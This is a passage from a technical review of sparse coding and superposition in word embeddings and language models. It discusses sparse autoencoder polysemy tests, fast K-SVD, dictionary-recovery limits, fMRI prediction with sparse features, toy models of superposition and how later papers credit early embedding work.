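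In Pythia and Gemma, the strongest feature stayed the same about as often when the meaning changed as when it didn't. GPT-2 did better, but its strongest feature still usually failed to distinguish the two senses. These results can't be used to rank the language models, because the autoencoders were trained in different ways and at different places in the network.

In the researchers' own autoencoders for the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 60 percent with 6,144 features to 67 percent with 49,152, then fell slightly with twice as many. A shortage of features therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem.

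Newer types of autoencoder replace ReLU with functions that give a closer fit for the same number of nonzero weights, but they did worse on this test. ReLU had an F1 score of 0.76 for detecting pairs with the same meaning. The alternatives scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than the 0.67 a program would get by always answering "same". Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a better fit and greater sparsity don't necessarily produce features with a single meaning.

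The test is strict, because a sense could have its own feature without that feature being the strongest. To see what the strongest features represented, the researchers checked which next tokens each feature made more likely in GPT-2. For *space*, these included *flight* and *gravity* for one sense and *occupied* and *vacated* for the other. For *ball* in the sense of a dance, however, they included *oons* and *istics*, which complete *balloons* and *ballistics*. That feature seems to represent the word's spelling rather than its meaning.

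These results are less encouraging than the example of *left* in BERT, and they are better evidence about typical words because they cover many words that nobody selected for a good result. But Minegishi and colleagues used a stricter test. They required the strongest feature to separate two uses of a word, while Yun and colleagues showed only that one atom in the dictionary could.

They also found that, from about the sixth layer onwards, different meanings more often activated different features. This fits the idea that a model separates senses gradually. It is weak evidence by itself because, as the researchers point out, features chosen at random would differ nearly every time.

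### K-SVD on millions of activations

Sparse autoencoders replaced K-SVD largely because K-SVD was slow, but that is now less of a problem. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) made the algorithm up to 10,000 times faster. Their version takes about eight minutes for 2.6 million vectors from Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 atoms, and they estimate that a standard version would take more than 30 days.

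They made three main changes. Their program calculates the inner products between all atoms in advance, so each step of the greedy search needs only a lookup and an addition. It updates many atoms at once on separate processors, instead of one after another. Each round uses a new batch of 65,536 vectors instead of the whole dataset. The search is also simpler than the one described earlier, because it does not recompute the weights of atoms it has already selected.

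They compared the results with sparse autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tests that measure, among other things, how well single features detect known concepts and whether a short description fits the texts in which a feature is active. With 4,096 atoms, K-SVD beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on nearly everything except the description test. It was also generally competitive with newer autoencoders, except on that test. On vectors from an image network, it reproduced the data slightly better than an autoencoder did (0.817 against 0.794) but was worse at detecting known concepts with a single atom (0.893 against 0.932).

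Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may perform similarly because both are close to the best possible result. This is plausible for reproducing vectors from a few atoms. But both methods have the same goal, so they could give similar results and still miss the features that the network uses.

The descriptions may have scored poorly because K-SVD produced many nearly parallel atoms, including some pairs that were almost identical. When the researchers learned the atoms in groups, with each group fitting what the previous groups had left unexplained, the atoms became less similar and the descriptions improved, but the fit to the original vectors became slightly worse.

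### When the original features cannot be recovered

The similarity between atoms limits how many of them a greedy search can reliably identify in one vector. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in a dictionary, orthogonal matching pursuit is guaranteed to find the right atoms when their number k satisfies

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

This assumes that the dictionary is known and that the vector is an exact sum. To guarantee success with five atoms, no two atoms in the dictionary may have a cosine above 0.11. The discourse atoms surely break this rule, since those for jazz and rock music point in similar directions. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the most evenly spread set of 4,096 atoms would have a μ of about 0.014, which guarantees success only up to k = 36. Valentin and colleagues used up to 80 atoms per vector. The condition covers the worst case, so a search can succeed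 without meeting it, but success is then not guaranteed.

Finding the dictionary itself is harder. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result implying that the number of vectors required grows at least with the square of the number of atoms, and that noise increases it further. Arora and colleagues had only one vector per vocabulary word. A language model produces a new vector for every word it processes, which makes larger dictionaries feasible.

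*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where the true features are known. It assumes that a network stores a list of features x as a shorter vector Wx, where each column of W is the direction of one feature. For a simplified autoencoder, the paper proves that under certain conditions on these directions, an optimal solution calculates ReLU(WᵀWx). Its weights are therefore the inner products of Wx with the true directions, with negative values set to zero, even though the training data doesn't include those directions.

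This gives the correct answer if only one feature is active at a time, but it can fail when several are. In one of their examples, the network stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the true weights are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

A greedy search does better on this example. It returns weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reproduce the vector exactly but aren't the true weights. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every true weight leaves the vector unchanged, and no method could tell the two sets of weights apart from the vector alone. The encoder's error is therefore avoidable, but the network has also stored too little information to recover all three features.

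Cui and colleagues propose giving less importance to the entries of the vector that mix the most features, and report that this improves the results. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead addresses the encoder's error by replacing the single step with matching pursuit, the kind of greedy search that K-SVD uses.

Even with a perfect encoder, researchers would not know how many features to look for. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that features split into narrower ones or merge into broader ones when researchers change the settings, and that there is no accepted definition for deciding which version is the basic unit. Arora and colleagues found that most atoms reappeared when they restarted K-SVD, but they kept the settings the same.

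### Atoms as predictors of brain activity

Neuroscientists have used the same decomposition to study how the brain represents meaning. Researchers commonly record brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while people listen to stories, then use regression to predict the activity at each location from the vectors of the words in the stories. It can be hard to tell from the regression whether a location responds to, for example, words about time, because the entries of a word vector have no clear meaning and several concepts can overlap in the same directions.

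Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, therefore converted word embeddings into larger, sparse vectors whose entries are non-negative weights on "concept atoms", and used these weights to predict brain activity. The new model predicted it as well as the original embeddings did, and also let them separate overlapping brain areas that respond to time, space and number.

Klindt and colleagues report a similar outcome from an earlier study. NNSE, the sparse word vectors from 2012, predicted fMRI signals about as well as ordinary vectors, but people picked the odd word out 92 percent of the time with the sparse vectors and 46 percent with the ordinary ones. In both studies, sparse coding made the predictors interpretable but did not improve the predictions. Because the atoms predicted no better, the brain data also do not show that they are closer to the brain's own categories.

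Lepori and colleagues (2026) apply the method to language models, using features from sparse autoencoders to predict high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people. They include surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, as a separate predictor. Otherwise, a feature that is often active on unexpected words could seem to predict a response to meaning when the brain was responding to surprise.

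## What the result shows about superposition

In the abstract of their final paper, Arora and colleagues describe the senses of a word as being in "linear superposition" within its vector. Researchers who study neural networks now mostly use *superposition* for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is any property of the input, such as a text being in French. The word therefore covers three claims:

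- Sense mixing: a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors of its senses.
- Sparse atoms: every word's vector is approximately a sum of a few directions from a shared stock, and this stock (2,000) is larger than the number of dimensions (300).
- Feature superposition: a network with too few dimensions stores more features than dimensions in its activations, and computes with them even though they interfere with one another.

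The work from 2016 to 2018 strongly supports sense mixing and moderately supports sparse atoms. It provides little evidence about feature superposition, because a word embedding is a fixed table of vectors that computes nothing.

### Extra dimensions would not separate the senses

The explanation for sense mixing does not depend on the number of dimensions. The contexts of *tie* come from several senses, so their average is a mixture. The row of PMI values for *tie* has 60,000 entries, one for each word in the vocabulary, instead of 300. That is plenty of space, but the row still combines the clothing and football senses. Neither the logarithmic weights of 2016 nor the frequency weights of 2018 include the number of dimensions.

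A word's senses mix in its vector because the corpus spells them the same way. Labeling each occurrence by sense, as Iacobacci and colleagues did with a program, stops the mixing, even though the same number of dimensions then has to hold more vectors. Feature superposition would instead call for more dimensions for the same features.

Word senses in an embedding also differ from features in a network in how often they are present together. Features can share dimensions with little interference if they rarely occur together. *Tie* hardly ever means both a garment and a drawn match in the same sentence, so a network with a separate feature for each meaning could let those features overlap. But a program that looks up the vector for *tie* gets both senses every time, with the same weights.

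Having fewer dimensions makes the senses harder to recover, but it does not cause them to mix. In 300 dimensions, a rare sense with a cosine of 0.10 is lost among chance similarities. In 60,000 dimensions, it would stand out clearly, because unrelated random vectors typically have cosines of only about 0.004. The pseudoword tests support the weighted sum, but they are not evidence that running out of dimensions makes a network share directions.

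### Sharing that does come from lack of space

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a shortage of dimensions can lead small networks to share them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through the simplest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature f₁ and f₂ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores only the difference:

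h = f₁ − f₂

Since ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, the same value as when neither is present. With p = 0.05, that happens once in 400 inputs on average, and the decoder explains about 95 percent of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder explains only 50 percent, however rare the features are. Sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of 0.005 per input, compared with 0.05 for storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other.

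Elhage and colleagues trained networks to find such arrangements by themselves. Each network compressed a list of features x into a shorter vector Wx, then approximated the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When most features were usually present, a network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. When the features were equally important and each was present 5 percent of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

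Another of their networks had to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. If features don't share neurons, each one needs two, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still calculated useful approximations. The experiment supports one part of the feature superposition claim, that networks can compute despite interference. The work on word senses has no equivalent of this part.

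In these experiments, sharing dimensions between features helps only if a nonlinear step filters out the interference. A linear version of the compression network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved a related result for a network that cubes its outputs instead of applying ReLU. Cubing shrinks an interference of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a true value of 1 unchanged. They measured how much a network with d dimensions reduces the squared error compared with always outputting zero. The reduction is of order pd if each dimension represents one feature, and no linear network can exceed that order. With cubing and overlapping directions, the reduction can reach order pd³, provided there are more than d³ features and p is below about 1/d³. Ignoring constants, this is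 a hundred times larger when d = 10.

The result for linear networks also depends on penalizing false signals. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein scored a linear network only on how well it rebuilt one target feature, and the network could then fit dozens of features into two dimensions. Commenters on their post objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy.

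Word embeddings are closer to the linear case. In the simplified version of word2vec that Karkada and colleagues solved exactly, training keeps the leading eigenvectors of a table of co-occurrence statistics, much as a linear network keeps the principal components of its data. The comparison is inexact because word2vec's own objective contains a nonlinear function. But in the networks that rebuild every feature, superposition needed both a shortage of dimensions and a step that filters out interference, and the proof of the Linearity Assertion uses neither.

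Even for trained language models, the evidence for feature superposition is partly indirect. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their small networks to real ones. Four years later, Shi and colleagues found no trained network in which anyone had listed features and shown that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

### Are the atoms there, or does the algorithm create them?

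Sparse atoms are closer to feature superposition than sense mixing is. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition means having more features than dimensions, and that it can occur in a word embedding. If the 2,000 discourse atoms are real features of a 300-dimensional embedding, then that embedding exhibits superposition.

However, the analysts chose the number 2,000 after comparing repeated runs. K-SVD returns as many atoms as its user requests, even from random vectors. A count based on a fitted dictionary has the same weakness. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measures superposition as the number of effective features per neuron, calculated from how evenly activity is spread over the entries of a sparse autoencoder. In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. But 2,000 equally used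 atoms in 300 dimensions would give a ratio of 6.7 even if they were fitted to noise.

Three controls would help show whether the atoms describe real structure. The table compares them with what Arora and colleagues report in their final paper.

| Control | Question it answers | Reported in the final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How much of a word's vector do its five atoms leave unexplained? | No figure |
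| Random vectors with the same covariance | Would vectors without any senses fit as well? | No such test |
| Stability across runs | Do the atoms depend on the random starting point? | "A large fraction" recur, with no number |

The reconstruction error means little unless it is compared with the error for random vectors. By a rough calculation, the best five of 2,000 random directions account for about a fifth of the squared length of a random vector in 300 dimensions. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 of those dimensions, the best five would account for about half. Real word vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the random vectors need the same covariance as the word vectors. K-SVD would also adapt its atoms to the random vectors, which would raise both figures.

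Later work on sparse autoencoders shows why such controls matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normally trained autoencoders with versions that kept part of the network frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse at preserving a language model's output. A version whose random directions could move slightly did about as well as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder, and sometimes better. When classifiers had to detect concepts from five entries, the frozen versions trailed by only 3 to 8 percent.

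Shi and colleagues also describe a test, from the same work, on artificial data with known features. The autoencoder explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. Recovery was almost complete with a different way of generating the data and matching the directions. The results show that a good fit is weak evidence that the individual directions are correct. They are for sparse autoencoders, so they don't show that discourse atoms fail in the same way.

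### What supports the atoms anyway

Several findings suggest that the atoms are more than products of the algorithm. The best evidence is that most of them recur when the algorithm is run again. If word vectors were scattered evenly in all directions, we could rotate a good set of atoms and get another equally good set, so we wouldn't expect two runs to find the same atoms. The recurrence therefore shows that the vectors have some structure.

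That structure could just be clusters of similar words. A tight group such as *membrane*, *mitochondria* and *cytosol* would produce an atom in every run, whether or not other words' vectors are sums that include that atom. All the runs also used the same word vectors. A harder test would be to train embeddings on two separate halves of the corpus, align them, and compare their atoms.

Most of the atoms also have a recognizable subject, but people can find a subject in random directions too. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which confident descriptions fitted 82 percent of random directions and 80 percent of the model's own coordinates. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the 2,000 discourse atoms. Arora and colleagues think the meaningless atoms they discarded absorb patterns their model of text cannot explain, such as grammar and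 very common words.

The third argument is that the atoms match human judgements of sense. The police lineup test supports the claim that word vectors mix senses more than the claim that they are made of sparse atoms, because ordinary word vectors did as well without any atoms. Sorting passages by sense is a better test of the atoms because the program relies on them, and it did about as well as methods with a separate vector for each sense.

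These findings make it likely that a few shared directions give a useful description of a word. They are weaker evidence that the description needs more directions than the embedding has dimensions. To test that, we could repeat the experiments with 300 atoms or fewer and see whether the scores fall. The final paper says that about 2,000 atoms worked best, but gives no scores for smaller sets.

### Would 2,000 atoms fit into 300 dimensions?

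Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements, gives a rough answer. Suppose a vector is a sum of k atoms out of m, and we want to find out which atoms it contains and with what weights. The number of dimensions this requires is of the order of k · ln(m/k). For five atoms out of 2,000, that is

5 × ln(2,000/5) ≈ 5 × 5.99 ≈ 30

The estimate grows with the number of possible combinations. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose five atoms from 2,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 33.

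A 300-dimensional embedding has ten times the estimated number of dimensions, so its size does not rule out a stock of 2,000 atoms. But the calculation assumes that each vector is a sum of five atoms, so it cannot be evidence for that. It also leaves out a constant factor and assumes that the atoms are known and arranged favourably, as random directions usually are. However, discourse atoms for related subjects point in similar directions, and five of them only approximate a word's vector.

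The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the weights are recovered. The estimate of 30 applies to a search for the sparsest combination. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear map has to return all the weights, the number needed grows almost as fast as k². On the order of k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough, where ε is the largest error allowed in any weight. For our numbers, k² ln(m) is 25 × 7.6 = 190, and dividing by ε² with ε = 0.1 gives 19,000, far more than 300. A linear map may need fewer than that, but the wide margin between 30 and 300 depends on using a search.

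The formula doesn't explain why there should be 2,000 atoms either. If every word has five atoms, the estimate reaches the embedding's 300 dimensions only at about 6 × 10²⁶ atoms. Elhage and colleagues point out that the exponential growth behind this figure disappears if each feature is present in a fixed share of inputs, because the number of atoms per word then grows with the total number of atoms. At the present share of 5 in 2,000, the estimate reaches 300 at about 20,000 atoms, with 50 atoms per word. In both cases 2,000 atoms is well below the limit, which makes it less likely that a shortage of dimensions determined the number of atoms.

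### Why related atoms overlap

Only 300 directions can be at right angles to each other in 300 dimensions, so 2,000 atoms have to overlap. The overlap can be small, however. A result called the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues use to calculate the minimum interference, says that at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of

√((2,000 − 300) / (300 × 1,999)) ≈ 0.05

or more. The overlap between related atoms is probably much larger. Arora and colleagues found that two directions tend to look similar to people, judging by the words near them, if their inner product is above 0.85, and quite different if it is below 0.5. A lack of space cannot explain why related atoms, such as those for jazz and rock music, lie close together, since a network trying only to avoid interference would keep atoms as far apart as possible.

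Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation. Most earlier experiments used features that are rare and occur independently of each other, but words in real text are strongly correlated. Prieto and colleagues took 10,000 common words and recorded which of them occurred in each of 1.6 million passages from the text collection WikiText-103. They then trained the type of network that Elhage and colleagues had used to compress each list of words and rebuild it. Every word is a feature with its own direction wᵢ, so the network also learns a word embedding. Its output for word i is

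ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, and the sum runs over all other words j. This sum is the interference.

Interference can help when words tend to occur together. Suppose the vector for *Christmas* has a squared length of 0.5, its inner product with the vector for *December* is 0.3, and bᵢ is −0.2. If only *Christmas* is present, the output for *Christmas* is 0.3, although the correct answer is 1. If *December* is present too, the output rises to 0.6. If *December* is present without *Christmas*, the output is only 0.1, so the false signal is small.

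These numbers are invented, but Prieto and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks. For *Beatles* and the surnames of the band's members, the network explained more than half of the variance in real passages, but almost none when each word was presented alone. In 81 percent of the passages containing *Beatles*, the other words improved the reconstruction. *December* also helped reconstruct *Christmas*, but when all twelve months were present, their effects on *Christmas* almost cancelled out.

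Related words end up with similar directions. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by subject. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when the researchers penalized large weights during training. Filtering out interference requires directions with a length of about 1, so the total squared length is roughly the number of words stored. A network that uses correlations needs a total roughly equal to the number of dimensions, so its penalty is smaller.

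A smaller experiment shows when each arrangement occurs. The researchers gave a network 12 features whose correlations form a circle, like those between the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the others, so superposition disappeared. Adding dimensions did not have this effect on the senses of *tie*.

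The clusters that Prieto and colleagues found resemble the groups of related discourse atoms. In both, directions are similar when the words or topics they represent occur in similar text, even though a network that only avoided interference would separate them. This resemblance doesn't prove a common cause, because the features in Prieto and colleagues' work are single words, while an atom is a direction that K-SVD fits to many word vectors after they have been trained.

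The arrangement is called linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover the features. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. A linear network also produces linear superposition when it keeps the principal components of correlated data. A word embedding could therefore have more meaningful directions than dimensions without the packing and filtering seen in the networks with independent features.

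Arora and colleagues write that the topic vector at a typical place in a text seems to be a combination of about three or four atoms. This is closer to this kind of superposition than anything they say about senses, because the atoms would all be present at once, like the features in a network's activations, whereas the senses of a word are alternatives. But Arora and colleagues say only that their experiments suggest this, and they left its use in analysing text to future work.

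### How later work gives credit

Elhage and colleagues call the Princeton work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. They credit it with the idea that a word's vector may be a superposition of its meanings, and with extending this to many sparse atoms, which Goh then explored in other kinds of vectors. They also write that they know of no earlier work that unambiguously demonstrated feature superposition in neural networks. The two statements are consistent because the Princeton group had the term and a method for decomposing the sums, whereas Elhage and colleagues knew the true features of their small networks and could show that a shortage of dimensions made them overlap.

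Papers from 2026 differ in how they credit the early work on word embeddings. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to one of Anthropic's language models, says that the modern notion of superposition appears in early work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. This is fair as a history of the idea, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the early work had already found that networks have too few dimensions for their features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) instead presents *Toy Models of Superposition* as the seminal work on the topic and traces later research from there to sparse autoencoders. Prieto and colleagues discuss word2vec and GloVe but do not cite the Princeton paper, although they too study how a word's single vector reflects the words that appear near it.

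Shi and colleagues most clearly separate superposition from classical sparse coding. They begin their history of superposition in 2022 and discuss Arora and colleagues under sparse coding, as an earlier application of that method to internal representations. They assign questions about interference, and about when sharing reduces error, to the later literature on small networks. Their summary overstates the result when it says that sparse coding recovers the sense vectors. The algorithm returns atoms for topics, which match the senses of a word like *spring* only loosely.
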